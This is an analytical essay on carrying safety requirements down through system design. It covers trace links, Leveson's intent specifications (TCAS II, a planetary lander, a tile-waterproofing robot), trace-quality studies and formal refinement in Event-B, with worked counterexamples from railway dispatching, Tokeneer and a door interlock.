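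The fault trees for the second and third architectures are identical, so the model shows two control units in separate places as exactly as safe as the cheaper design, which has two channels in one unit. In a real aircraft, a fire or a leak might destroy both channels of the single unit. The researchers acknowledge that this could break the assumption of independence and leave the matter to a later common cause analysis.

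### Work from 2025 and 2026

The tools of 2014 and 2015 check a division that an engineer has already made. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) describes a program that computes part of the division for requirements that involve time. Given a target for the system and a contract for one component, the program works out what the missing component must do. In the paper's example of automatic emergency braking, a car 5 metres from an obstacle may travel at no more than 4 metres per second in the next second. The car follows speed commands to within 0.5 metres per second, so the missing component, a supervisor, must command no more than 3.5 metres per second. The method may demand more of a component than necessary, but it reduces how much the engineer has to foresee.

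Narter and colleagues also had to repair an assumption in the case study they adapted. The original assumption was that the "urgent" and "warning" traffic conditions would each keep clearing. That can be true even if the two conditions alternate forever, in which case the car never moves. The new version requires moments when neither condition is present.

The Italian group has continued in two directions. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unifying View of Fault Propagation Analyses and Notations*, combine several earlier ways of modelling how faults spread, and extend the search for minimal combinations of failures to include faults that take time to spread. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, add sensor faults to a published model of an airliner's autopilot and triplicate the sensors.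 They use a formal model to generate test scenarios, simulate the aircraft in each, and check the recorded behaviour against the requirements. This method guarantees that the tests meet the user's definition of coverage, but doesn't prove that the requirements hold on every flight.

Even a component as small as the voter that combines the three sensors can leave cases unhandled. Under the published rule, if exactly one pair of readings agrees to within a threshold, the voter averages that pair. If all three pairs agree, or none do, it averages all three readings. Two sensors that drift towards zero at the same rate will therefore outvote the healthy one. The rule also omits the case where exactly two pairs agree. With a threshold of 10 and readings of 0, 8 and 16, the middle reading agrees with both of the others, but they do not agree with each other, so the rule gives no output.

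## What trace links and intent specifications record

Many people work on the requirements between the first list of hazards and the finished system, so engineers record where each requirement came from. The basic entry in that record is a *trace link*, which connects an item at one level to the items at another that explain or implement it. An engineer can follow links down from a hazard to find what is supposed to prevent it, or up from a piece of code to find out why it is there. According to NASA's software handbook, links in both directions should confirm that the design, code and tests account for every requirement, and should make misinterpretation less likely as engineers refine the requirements.

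Trace links are good for finding omissions. A requirement with no link downwards was probably forgotten, like the one missing from the Mars Polar Lander's software requirements. An item with no link upwards is either unnecessary or a derived requirement. A program can find both kinds of gap. Links help much less with misinterpretation. In the Warsaw aircraft, a link from "on the ground" to the shock-absorber condition would have looked correct.

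### Seven models of one system

Leveson designed the *intent specification* to record reasons as well as connections. She describes it in *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a book chapter whose main example is TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on most commercial aircraft. An intent specification contains the same information as ordinary documentation, but arranges it in seven levels:

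| Level | Main contents |
|---|---|
| 0. Programme management | Project plans, the safety plan, progress |
| 1. System purpose | Goals, requirements, hazards, safety constraints, environmental assumptions, known limitations |
| 2. Design principles | The physical and engineering principles by which the system achieves its purpose |
| 3. Architecture | What each component does, seen from outside, and how the components interact |
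| 4. Design representation | Software and hardware designs |
| 5. Physical representation | Code and assembly instructions |
| 6. Operations | Manuals, training, maintenance, audits, error reports |

An upward link leads to the reason for an item, and a downward link shows how engineers implemented it. Sideways links connect items on the same level, such as a hazard and the constraint that should prevent it.

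Engineers also write the rationale and assumptions next to the items that depend on them. For example, TCAS II must protect aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots, on the assumption that each flies at no more than 600. Leveson warns that without such notes, numbers become "gospel" and everyone is afraid to change them. Another requirement covers up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. It is based on the assumption that traffic might become this dense by 1990 and would get no denser over the next 20 years, so the assumption covers only a limited period. Some assumptions also link to an audit procedure at level 6 for checking them once the system is in use.

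Leveson's levels differ from the levels in most other methods. *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission* (Owens, Herring and colleagues, 2008), which she co-wrote, explains that the levels are completely different models of the same system and "do not represent refinement". Refinement and decomposition happen inside each level. At level 1 of the TCAS specification, for instance, "TCAS must not interfere with the ground ATC system" (air traffic control) leads to narrower constraints on radio frequencies and transmission power.

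The step to level 2 introduces new ideas. One is *tau*, the approximate time in seconds until two aircraft are closest:

tau = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,200 knots have a tau of 30 seconds. Tau does not appear at level 1. The designers introduced it to decide when to warn a pilot. With tau alone, an aircraft half a nautical mile away and closing at only 20 knots could drift very close without setting off a warning, because its tau is 90 seconds. The designers therefore added a limit based on distance.

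A hazard list can stay complete as the design becomes more detailed, without a fresh argument, only if each detailed behaviour has a suitable counterpart at the higher level. The links between Leveson's levels do not supply these counterparts. Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist, in *Reducing the Effects of Requirements Changes through System Design*, call the mapping "not a mathematical relationship" and base it on design rationale and intent. A component may serve several purposes, and a purpose may need several components. Even if the hazard list at level 1 is complete, somebody still has to work out which behaviours at level 3 correspond to which hazards, and argue that no behaviour is left over.

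Leveson intends the links to help people find the reasons for a decision quickly, particularly when they are about to change it. She does not present them as a proof, and it would be unfair to judge them as one.

### A spacecraft that must land at 10 metres per second

Owens and colleagues illustrate the links with part of a specification for a spacecraft that lands on a planet. In slightly shortened form:

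| Level | Item | Links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accident: the spacecraft is damaged or destroyed | Down to the hazard |
| 1 | Hazard: it touches the surface at more than 10 m/s | Up to the accident, across to the constraint |
| 1 | Safety constraint: it must not touch the surface at more than 10 m/s | Across to the hazard, down to both design decisions |
| 2 | Design decision 1: a sensor with a range of −15 to 15 m/s measures vertical velocity during the descent | Up to the constraint, across to decision 2 |
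| 2 | Design decision 2: if the spacecraft detects a vertical velocity above 10 m/s, it enters "Landing Contingency Mode" | Up to the constraint, across to decision 1 |

The links are all in place. To find out whether the two design decisions guarantee the constraint, an engineer can look for a landing in which both decisions hold and the constraint fails. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) applies this test to engineering documents in general, by defining validity between needs, requirements and systems as logical consequence. An argument is valid in this sense if it has no counterexample. The spacecraft has at least four:

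- It descends at 9 m/s and drifts sideways at 5 m/s. The sensor measures only the 9, but the speed at contact is √(9² + 5²), or about 10.3 m/s.
- The sensor reads 10% low. It shows 9.9 m/s when the true speed is 11, so the spacecraft never enters the contingency mode.
- The spacecraft falls at 20 m/s, which is outside the sensor's range. If the software rejects the reading as a fault, it detects nothing.
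- The sensor detects 14 m/s at a height of 20 metres, and the contingency mode slows the craft by 2 m/s every second. It needs 24 metres to slow to 10 m/s, so it hits the ground at about 10.8.

The range also includes negative velocities, and the specification does not define which direction is positive. If downward is negative, a craft falling at 12 m/s has a velocity of −12 m/s, which is not "greater than 10".

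Some of these gaps are easy to close by adding assumptions. Suppose that the sensor works until contact, that its error is never more than 0.5 m/s, and that the craft never drifts sideways at more than 2 m/s. Let T be the reading above which the contingency mode starts. A craft that lands without starting it may then be descending at up to T + 0.5, so the constraint requires

(T + 0.5)² + 2² ≤ 10²

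which gives a T of about 9.3 m/s. The original threshold of 10 was therefore too high under these assumptions. For a craft that does enter the mode, the engineers still have to show that it can always slow down in the height that remains. That depends on engines, fuel and gravity, none of which appear in the two design decisions.

Owens and colleagues call the specification partial and mention two of the ways it could fail: thrusters that bring the craft down at 11 m/s, and a badly calibrated sensor. They define an upward link as meaning only that an item is "involved in the implementation" of the intent of a higher one. The velocity sensor is involved in a safe landing, but it isn't enough to ensure one.

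The accident can also occur without the hazard, so this one-item list is incomplete. For example, a spacecraft could touch down gently on the edge of a boulder, tip over and break.

A fuller example has similar gaps. *An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*, by Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, describes a robot for waterproofing the roughly 17,000 heat-resistant tiles under the Space Shuttle. One hazard is that the robot's base becomes unstable. The specification lists three causes: someone extends the arm without deploying the stabilising legs, the legs retract while the arm is extended, or the robot falls over "while crossing cover". It then links the hazard to two constraints. The arm may move only when the legs are deployed, and the legs must stay down until the arm is stowed. These constraints deal with the first two causes but not the third. A program that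 looked for missing links would not detect this gap, because the hazard is already linked to constraints.

The same specification requires the robot to slow down rapidly when the operator releases a safety switch, but it lists the rate of deceleration as "TBD". This item has three upward links, one of them to a safety constraint, so by the usual measures it is better documented than many finished items.

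### From links to arguments

A *satisfaction argument* explains why the lower-level items are enough. It uses the Jackson and Zave formula, in which a specification and facts about the world together imply a requirement. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) describes how engineers can chain such arguments from an organisation's objectives down to low-level requirements. It also divides each argument into an outer argument, which states in logic which behaviour entails the requirement, and an inner argument, which supports the outer one's claims in ordinary language. For the spacecraft, the outer argument would include the inequality above, and the inner argument would include the reasons for believing that the sensor's error never exceeds 0.5 m/s.

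Links can record part of such an argument if engineers give them more structure. *Semantic Decoupling* (Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist, 2010) reviews a proposal by Dick to group links, state how the items in a group combine, and attach a written rationale. An ordinary set of links does not distinguish "and" from "or". The spacecraft needs both its sensor and its contingency mode, while the airliner in the previous section needs any one of its normal, alternate or emergency brakes. A plain record would show each case as one requirement with several links beneath it, although removing one item would leave the spacecraft's requirement unmet, while the airliner's could still be met by the remaining brakes.

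Engineers can also label the links by type and let a program reason about them. *A Tool for Automated Reasoning About Traces Based on Configurable Formal Semantics* (2024) gives rules for types such as "refines", "requires", "satisfies" and "conflicts". If item *a* refines item *b*, and *b* requires *c*, then *a* requires *c* too. The tool uses such rules to derive links that nobody entered, and in a case study it detected an inconsistency between two requirements. But it takes the labels as given. If an engineer had wrongly labelled the velocity sensor as satisfying the landing constraint, the tool would have accepted the label and drawn further conclusions from it.

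A safer approach is to derive the links from a proof. When a model checker proves that a model has some property, it may have used only a small part of the model. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani and Gacek, 2016) presents an algorithm that identifies the parts the proof needed and tries to make that set as small as possible. The set can serve as a trace record in which each link means that the proof used that part of the model.

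Such a set can also expose mistakes in the model. If a proof of safe landing needs none of the design, the assumptions alone imply a safe landing and are probably too strong. If no proof needs some part of the design, that part may be unnecessary, or the list of properties may be missing one. Ghassabani and Gacek therefore suggest using their method to measure how completely a set of requirements covers a model.

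A proof gives only one way of meeting a requirement, and there may be others. Murugesan and colleagues (2016) proposed *complete traceability*, which means finding every minimal set of lower-level requirements that is sufficient for a property. Suppose the spacecraft has two velocity sensors, A and B, and either can start a contingency mode that works. There are two minimal sets:

{sensor A, contingency mode} and {sensor B, contingency mode}

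A record based on one proof might contain only the first set, and an engineer who relied on it could conclude that sensor B does nothing for safety. The full record shows that the contingency mode is essential and that either sensor can be removed as long as the other remains. An engineer can use the full record to see what a proposed change would do before making it.

The drawback is that there can be many minimal sets. If a property depends on ten functions and the system can perform each in two independent ways, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. "Complete" here refers to all the arguments available within one model, for one property. Complete traceability for the landing constraint would not cover the boulder, because no item in the model describes one.

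### TCAS II and the advisory that did not reverse

The TCAS II specification is a large, real-world example of how links work. TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, gives the pilot a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

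Leveson lists one relevant accident, a midair collision, and six hazards. The first hazard is that TCAS causes or contributes to a near midair collision, defined as two controlled aircraft violating minimum separation standards. Others include causing a controlled manoeuvre into the ground and interfering with air traffic control. She writes that there is "no right or wrong list of hazards", only an agreement on which to consider. This is true of the choice of losses, but once people have chosen the losses, a list of hazards can be wrong. Hers includes flying into the ground, which does not lead to the one accident she lists. TCAS offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and whether a collision with one would involve a listed hazard depends on how broadly one reads "contributes".

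Three items in the specification concern *reversals*, in which TCAS changes an advisory from climb to descend or the other way round. One constraint requires reversals to be "extremely rare". Leveson calls it vague and untestable, and found no definition of the phrase in the TCAS documents she had. A second constraint forbids a reversal when the pilot would have too little time to respond, including when the aircraft are less than 200 feet apart vertically and ten seconds or less from their closest approach. The third item, a level 2 design principle, explains why a reversal may be necessary. For example, communication between the two TCAS units might fail, and both might then choose the same direction. The principle has links up to the first constraint and to two places in the hazard analysis, and down to the detailed logic.

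According to Navarro and colleagues' 2010 paper, experts discovered the need for reversals about four years after engineers finished the original TCAS requirements and design, when the system was about to be tested on commercial flights. The design did not adequately cover an intruder whose pilot fails to follow the advisory, in which case TCAS has to change its advice to its own pilot. Adding reversals caused extensive changes to the system and software, and some of them introduced subtle errors that took years to find and correct.

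On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they obeyed him, so both aircraft descended. The experts had identified this kind of case years before. Both aircraft had a version of TCAS that could reverse an advisory, but it did not do so. A later version, 7.1, changed the reversal logic for aircraft that keep converging despite their advisories.

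Links played no part in the first discovery, because Leveson wrote levels 1 and 2 of the TCAS intent specification afterwards, as an experiment to show that such a specification was feasible. Her text already includes reversals. It is less clear whether links like hers could have exposed the remaining gap. An engineer who followed them from the reversal principle would have found a statement that reversals must be rare and an analysis of two units giving incompatible advice. At Überlingen, however, the two units gave compatible advice, and one crew did the opposite of what its unit advised.

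The closest environmental assumption in the specification is that the other aircraft "will not make an abrupt maneuver that thwarts the TCAS escape maneuver". An ordinary descent in the wrong direction is not abrupt, so neither this assumption nor the design principle covers it. None of the items that Leveson prints links to this assumption. One limit on climb performance links elsewhere, even though she describes it as making it easier for an intruder to thwart an advisory.

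In Leveson's model, TCAS, the air traffic controller and the airline all have authority over the pilot's response, and she notes that the designers must resolve any conflict between them. They decided that the pilot would follow TCAS immediately while the co-pilot told the controller by radio. Her list of unsafe actions by the pilot includes a manoeuvre that causes a near collision which would not otherwise have happened. If someone had linked that entry to the reversal principle, the engineers responsible for the logic would have had to specify what TCAS does when the pilot of the other aircraft makes such a manoeuvre. The hazard analysis itself raises that question, and a link could only have passed it to the right people.

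Links are also poor at showing when two requirements conflict. If two aircraft descend side by side, they may remain within 200 feet of each other until the end of the encounter. The second constraint then forbids a reversal in the last ten seconds, even if TCAS has only just established that the other pilot is disobeying. The constraint is reasonable because a late change of direction can itself cause a collision. But TCAS must also give advisories that avoid collisions, and it may be unable to meet both requirements. A context table like the ones Thomas uses would show the conflict in a single row.

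Leveson, Reese and Heimdahl, in *SpecTRM*, drew a similar lesson from specifying TCAS II. In their experience, expert reviewers find the most important errors, because no tool can include all the necessary knowledge of aviation rules, engineering and psychology. They based this on watching a large and varied group of reviewers work through a formal specification, not on measurements. Their experience is a good argument for putting reasons next to requirements, where reviewers will read them.

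Atherton (2005), in *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability*, makes a stronger claim for intent specifications. He examined several incidents at the aircraft engine company where he worked. In one, the two computers controlling an engine powered up at different times and commanded maximum fuel flow during a start. A brief fireball came out of the back of the engine, and the fuel valve failed to close when the pilot shut the engine down. Engineers found about seven errors in the requirements for that part of the software, only two of them new in that version. The company kept its assumptions in documents separate from its specifications. Atherton concludes that intent specifications and more thorough completeness checks could have caught the common problems in these incidents. He may be right, but he already knew what had gone wrong when he analyzed them, and Leveson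 supervised his thesis.

The case for links is stronger when engineers change a system. The 2002 gap was in logic that had already gone through one disruptive revision. Navarro and colleagues propose a matrix with requirements as rows and design principles as columns, and a mark wherever one depends on the other. If each requirement has its own principle, engineers can change one requirement without affecting the others. If the marks are spread across the matrix, changing one requirement can force changes to several principles, which in turn affect other requirements. Designers can use the matrix early to choose a design with fewer of these dependencies, but its usefulness depends on people entering the marks correctly.

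### How good real trace records are

The available studies suggest that records are often poor. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2013), Mader, Jones and colleagues evaluated the trace information in ten submissions that medical device manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to evaluate the products' safety promptly. *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Schloss Dagstuhl's summary of a 2015 research seminar, describes serious deficiencies in almost all the submissions. Links were missing or redundant, whole chains of links were absent, and some links joined items at an unhelpful level of detail. Reviewers found it very hard to understand why individual links existed. A later analysis of seven projects in the car, aviation, medical and space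 industries found similar problems.

For one study in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016), Rempel interviewed people from 17 software projects, most of them in fields such as insurance, finance and retail. He worked out which kinds of link each project needed for its own purposes, such as links between requirements and tests. Every project lacked at least one kind it needed, and the worst lacked eight. Only two projects had kinds they did not need. He relied on the interviews because the companies did not give him access to their documents.

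In another study Rempel used a program to compare the actual records of four open projects with published safety guidelines. From the aviation guideline DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, he derived eight kinds of link or chain of links. Each of the four projects lacked seven of them:

| Project | Links recorded | Missing because the project did not use that kind | Missing among the kinds it did use |
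|---|---|---|---|
| TOPCASED-SAM | 250 | 3,480 | 8 |
| TOPCASED-REQ | 56 | 2,115 | 0 |
| GeneAuto | 209 | 1,383 | 167 |
| RAMI | 553 | 1,377 | 74 |

The large numbers in the third column exaggerate the problem because they count chains as well as single links, so one missing link can appear several times. The projects are also not typical of safety-critical work, although Rempel treats them as such. Three make tools for software developers and the fourth controls network traffic. A manufacturer seeking approval for flight software would have a much stronger reason to keep good records. The last column is more informative because it shows how well each project did what it had set out to do. TOPCASED-REQ had no gaps of this kind, while GeneAuto lacked nearly as many links as it had recorded.

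The trace record was the same in both comparisons, but the result depended on the guideline. Measured against the car industry's ISO 26262, TOPCASED-SAM lacked only two kinds of link, which accounted for 1,268 missing links or chains. Like requirements judged by Leveson's criteria, a trace record is complete only relative to a list of what it should contain.

Rempel found no wrong links in any of the four projects, but he counted a link as wrong only if it was of the wrong kind. He would not have counted a link from a requirement to an unrelated test. Nobody in these studies checked requirement sufficiency, meaning whether the linked items were enough to satisfy the requirements above them. The studies also come from a small circle of researchers. Mäder co-wrote the study of medical devices, supervised Rempel's thesis and helped to organise the seminar.

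Engineers can now ask a language model to propose the missing links, which should make records easier to maintain. But the model's accuracy can be misleading if researchers score it against links that people have already recorded. A model that proposed exactly the 209 links in GeneAuto's record would score 100% but leave all 167 gaps unfilled. If it also proposed the 167 missing links, it would be more useful, but its precision would fall to 56% because only 209 of its 376 proposals would match the record.

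## What formal proof preserves from one level to the next

A trace link records that somebody thought two items were connected. If engineers also write a mathematical model of each level, they can use *formal refinement* to prove that the detailed design never does anything the higher level forbids. A detailed model refines a more abstract one if each of its behaviours (sequences of states), translated into the abstract model's vocabulary, is one that the abstract model allows.

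A refinement proof therefore shows that everything in the detailed model has a counterpart in the higher-level model. A complete hazard list needs this, among other things, to stay complete as the design becomes more detailed. The proof does not show that a death in the detailed model is represented as a death in the higher-level one, because that depends on the vocabulary and the translation, both of which the engineers choose.

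### The proof rules of Event-B

Event-B is a formal language for building models through refinement. A model has variables, events that change them, and *invariants*, which are statements that must hold in every state. Each event has a *guard*, a condition that must be true for the event to happen.

The simplest model of the level crossing has two yes-or-no variables, one for whether a train is on the crossing and one for whether a car is. The invariant is that they are never both "yes". A second model adds a barrier:

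| Event | Guard in the first model | Guard in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| A car enters | No train is on the crossing | The barrier is up |
| A train enters | No car is on the crossing | The barrier is down and no car is on the crossing |
| The barrier goes down | (no such event) | None |
| The barrier goes up | (no such event) | No train is on the crossing |

Trains and cars can leave at any time in both models. The engineers connect the models with a *gluing invariant*, in this case "if a train is on the crossing, the barrier is down". Let I be the first model's invariant, J the gluing invariant, G an event's guard in the first model and H its guard in the second. *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* (2014) and *Modelling an Aircraft Landing System in Event-B (Full Report)* (2014) describe the main things the engineers then have to prove:

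1. Guards may become stricter but not weaker: I and J and H ⇒ G.
2. Any change that a detailed event makes must match a change that the abstract event could make, and J must still hold afterwards.
3. A new event must leave the abstract variables unchanged, and J must still hold afterwards.

For cars, the first rule requires "the barrier is up" to imply "no train is on the crossing", which follows from the gluing invariant. If an engineer forgot the guard on raising the barrier, the barrier could rise with a train on the crossing. This would violate the gluing invariant, so the proof would fail and the engineer would find the mistake.

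Real equipment has no direct access to the train's position. At Norwich Road, the barriers rose when the equipment no longer detected an approaching train. An engineer who used this condition as the guard could complete the proof only by adding the statement that the equipment detects every nearby train. Writing that statement down is useful, but it was false that weekend, and the proof would still have succeeded.

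In the model, the guard on trains makes a train wait until the barrier is down. A real train waits only if a signal tells the driver to stop and the driver obeys, so the guard is an assumption about the environment.

### Why "never" carries down

If the first crossing model never has a train and a car together, and the second model refines it, then the second model never has them together either. By the definition of refinement, translating every state of the second model's behaviour into the first model's vocabulary gives a behaviour that the first model allows. If the second model could reach a state with a train and a car together, its behaviour up to that moment would translate into one that the first model allows and that ends with a train and a car together, which contradicts the assumption about the first model.

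Refinement preserves a "never" property because a single behaviour, observed up to some moment, is enough to break it. This holds for any number of refinements in a row. Formal refinement is attractive for safety because engineers can prove the property once, in a model small enough to understand, and then only have to prove that each step is a refinement.

A refinement proof can keep a listed hazard out of the detailed design, but it cannot reveal a danger that the design adds if the abstract model has no terms to describe it. *Modelling an Aircraft Landing System in Event-B* explains that the effect of a new event must not be observable in the abstract model. An event in which a barrier comes down on a cyclist meets this requirement, because it changes neither the position of the train nor the position of the car. If a modeller had added an event for the coming loose of the road panel that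 derailed the train at Croxton, that event would have met it too.

### Confidentiality and other properties that refinement can lose

The standard example of a property that does not carry down is confidentiality. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) illustrates the problem with a specification that lets a program output either "true" or "false". Suppose the computer also stores a secret that is either true or false, and a programmer makes the program output the secret:

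| Secret | Output | Allowed by the specification | Possible in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | Yes |
| True | False | Yes | No |
| False | True | Yes | No |
| False | False | Yes | Yes |

The program does nothing that the specification forbids, so it is a correct refinement. But an observer who sees "true" now knows the secret, whereas under the specification either secret could have produced that output. Confidentiality depended on the two behaviours that the programmer removed. Removing behaviours cannot break a safety property of the form "X never happens".

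Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox, and call properties of whole sets of behaviours *hyperproperties*. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) gives another example, a limit on the average response time over all runs. A refinement that kept only the slow runs could exceed the limit.

The problem also occurs in published algorithms. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) replaces a program's simple stack, a common way of storing data, with one that several parts of the program can use at once. The new stack refines the old one, but the order in which the computer runs the parts can now leak a secret. Engineers can prevent such leaks by proving additional properties. Kammüller's *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (2024) gives conditions under which a refinement is secure, with a flight radar system as the example. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement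 for Concurrent Systems* (2025) shows that some earlier conditions are not enough when other components can observe intermediate steps.

Independence between two backup channels can disappear in the same way. If "secret" in the table is replaced with "channel A works" and "output" with "channel B works", a specification that lets each channel work or fail allows all four rows. A design in which the channels always fail together uses only two of those rows, so it is a valid refinement, but it invalidates a failure budget that assumes independence. Ordinary refinement concerns which behaviours are possible, not how often they happen, so a sensor that may sometimes fail can be refined into one that always fails.

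Refinement does not guarantee progress either. Guards can become so strict that no event can ever happen, and a crossing where nothing moves satisfies every "never" property. *Security Policy Enforcement Through Refinement Process* (2010) therefore requires separate proofs that some event is always possible and that new events cannot go on for ever. For the second proof, engineers find a whole number that each new event reduces but that never drops below zero, according to *A CSP Account of Event-B Refinement* (2011). The crossing model above has no such number, because its barrier could go up and down for ever without anything crossing.

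Even these extra proofs guarantee little. The version in *GeneSyst* (2010) requires only that if some event was possible at the higher level, some event, not necessarily the same one, is possible at the lower level. A crossing whose barrier never rises would pass as long as trains kept running, even though cars could never cross. The landing at Warsaw depended on one particular event, the release of the spoilers and reversers.

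A proof can cover timing only if the model includes it. The second crossing model specifies the order of events but not their timing. Its barrier could take an hour to come down and the proof would still hold, because the train in the model waits.

### Train dispatching, from six postulates to code

The strongest case for carrying safety requirements down by proof is a study of train dispatching by Stuphorn and colleagues. Many lightly used single-track lines in Germany have no signals. Instead, a dispatcher sends train crews messages giving them permission to enter each section of track, or *block*. Administrative law sets the protocol for railways that the state does not own. Sieker formalised this protocol with ontological hazard analysis, the method Stuphorn had used for the car bus.

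The top level has only trains, blocks and three relations. A train may be in a block. It may have permission to occupy the block under central responsibility, which is the normal arrangement, or under local responsibility, which is a special case. The analysts listed 256 statements in this language, used elementary logic to reduce them to a couple of dozen that differed in meaning, and then picked out the six that concerned safety. Four of these imply the other two:

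- A train with central permission for a block does not also have local permission for it.
- A train in a block has one permission or the other.
- If a train has local permission for a block, no other train has central permission for it.
- If a train has central permission for a block, no other train has central permission for it.

This answers Ladkin's question "How do you know?" unusually well, because the analysts claim to have considered everything their language can express. The number 256 is puzzling, though, because it is the number of truth functions of three yes-or-no statements, while two trains and one block give six statements, which have 2⁶⁴. The analysts must have restricted the search in some way. *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions*, Ladkin's later chapter on the method, refers readers to Sieker's thesis for the details.

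The six postulates are complete only for that language. They allow two trains with local permission in the same block, which fits the exception for special cases, but those trains can still collide. The language cannot describe a broken rail or a car on the track.

Each later level adds vocabulary:

| Level | New vocabulary | Safety postulates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trains, blocks, permissions | 6 |
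| 1 | Stations, station tracks, the line between stations | 12 |
| 2 | Requests for clearance, clearances, refusals, known obstructions | 2 new ones |
| 3 | Messages between crews and dispatcher | (carried down from above) |

At level 1, a block is either a track in a station or the line between two stations, and the analysts define what it means for a train to be in each. To prove the higher-level requirements, they needed a requirement at level 2 that nobody could have written earlier. If one train has clearance for a block, the dispatcher must not give another train clearance for it in either direction. Their method counts the negation of this requirement, two trains with clearance for the same block, as a new hazard, but for the railway as a whole it is a new cause of two trains being in one block.

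At each of these lower levels, the analysts described the whole operation as a single state machine and proved that it refined the previous one. They then split the last machine into a driver and a dispatcher who exchange messages, and proved that the pair behaves like the single machine. Phil Thornley of SparkSure wrote the corresponding procedures in SPARK, a programming language whose annotations let tools prove properties of the code. His proofs connect the code to the annotations and the annotations to the message design, completing a continuous chain of proofs from the six postulates to the code.

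Stuphorn and colleagues conclude that no risk remains in the logic of the program. Their proof does not cover risks from the compiler, the hardware that runs the program, the communications equipment, or human factors such as whether people use the system as intended. *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* adds a further risk, the transfer of the compiled program to the machine.

Another risk is easy to miss in the words "known obstructions". The dispatcher has no equipment for locating trains and knows only what the crews report. If a train leaves a wagon behind and its crew reports that it has arrived, the next train can hit the wagon even if everyone follows the protocol correctly. This risk comes from the translation, which replaced "the block is empty" with "no obstruction is known", although it could also be called a human factor.

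The study shows that formal proof can preserve a safety requirement all the way to code. Its success depended on a very simple top level, and *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* warns that analysts cannot make the top level this simple for every system. The system described in the published account could be built, but was not in use on a railway.

### A door that needed an assumption about people

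Proof can also help engineers discover what they are assuming. SHARCS, a method published in 2024, combines an STPA-style analysis of actions with Event-B refinement. Its developers applied it to a level crossing and, as their main example, to Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room called an enclave.

At the top level, the system can fail by letting an unauthorised user into the enclave or by keeping an authorised user out. The model has a set of authorised users and a set of users in the enclave, and its invariant is that everyone in the enclave is authorised. The guard on entering requires the user to be authorised.

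The first refinement adds a door, and the guard on entering becomes "the door is open". To show that this guard is no weaker than the original, the developers had to prove that anyone who could walk through an open door was authorised. That required a new invariant, that everybody next to an open door is authorised. To preserve it, they also had to assume that people approach the door only when it is closed.

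The proof then worked, but the model did not describe a usable door. When the developers stepped through scenarios, they found that an authorised user could leave the door open, and nobody else could then approach it. An unauthorised person standing outside could also trap an authorised user inside.

The developers replaced the model with one in which people can approach an open door. The new invariant requires that whenever the door is open, a user is in the enclave or an authorised user is beside the door. The developers assume that these people will prevent tailgating, in which someone follows an authorised user in. The new model is closer to the original Tokeneer designers' view, but it relies more on users. Someone working at the far end of the enclave satisfies the invariant but may not even see the door.

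Each door model refines the top level under its own assumptions, but the second does not refine the first. Choosing between them required a judgement about people that no prover could make. The main benefit of the proof was that it made the developers choose openly. With an ordinary set of requirements, they could have gone from "only authorised users may enter" to "the door opens only for authorised users" without anybody mentioning tailgating.

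Later levels add a lock, an alarm, a card and a fingerprint reader. The reader checks that the person holding a card is its owner, but it may fail to recognise the owner. SHARCS normally links a component's failures to failures one level up. A failure to recognise the owner has no counterpart at the card level, because that level has no fingerprint check. Its counterpart is at the top level, where the list included an authorised user being unable to enter from the start. As with the car bus, the design added another way for a listed failure to happen.

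The developers used theorem provers to show that unauthorised users stay out, but they mainly ran scenarios by hand to check that authorised users can get in. Hand-run scenarios are weaker evidence than proof, and refinement can lose this second kind of property.

### The door interlock exchange of 2010

Stating assumptions formally can also expose gaps in somebody else's hazard analysis. In 2010 Daniel Jackson of MIT, Seater's co-author, examined a textbook problem that appears in Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. A door covers a dangerous power source, and an interlock must cut the power when someone opens the door. Jackson (2010), in *How to Prevent Disasters*, sets out the requirement that nobody touches the source while it is live, together with a design and some assumptions:

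- Closing the door covers the source, and nobody can touch it unless it is exposed.
- When the door opens, a sensor stops showing "closed".
- When the sensor stops showing "closed", the controller sends an "off" command, which makes the source dead.
- The controller sends "on" only while the sensor shows "closed".

Jackson tested whether the assumptions were sufficient with Alloy, a tool that searches every case up to a chosen size for one in which the assumptions hold and the requirement fails. Alloy found a case in which the source was live and exposed from the start, so he added the initial conditions. It then found one in which somebody opened the door and touched the source before the controller had turned it off, so he added the assumption that nobody touches the source within one step of opening the door. The next search covered 2,366 cases and found no counterexample.

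The assumption about touching does not change the design. It is true only if the power goes off before a hand can reach the source, and an engineer has to measure that. Jackson's general procedure allows three responses to a counterexample: reduce the goal, rely on more assumptions, or fix the design. All three can produce a valid proof, but only fixing the design makes the equipment safer.

Jackson also lists reasons a clean result can be misleading. An assumption may be wrong, the model may omit an interaction, or the requirement may be badly expressed. The search may be too small, or the tool may be faulty. The assumptions may also contradict one another, in which case any conclusion follows from them.

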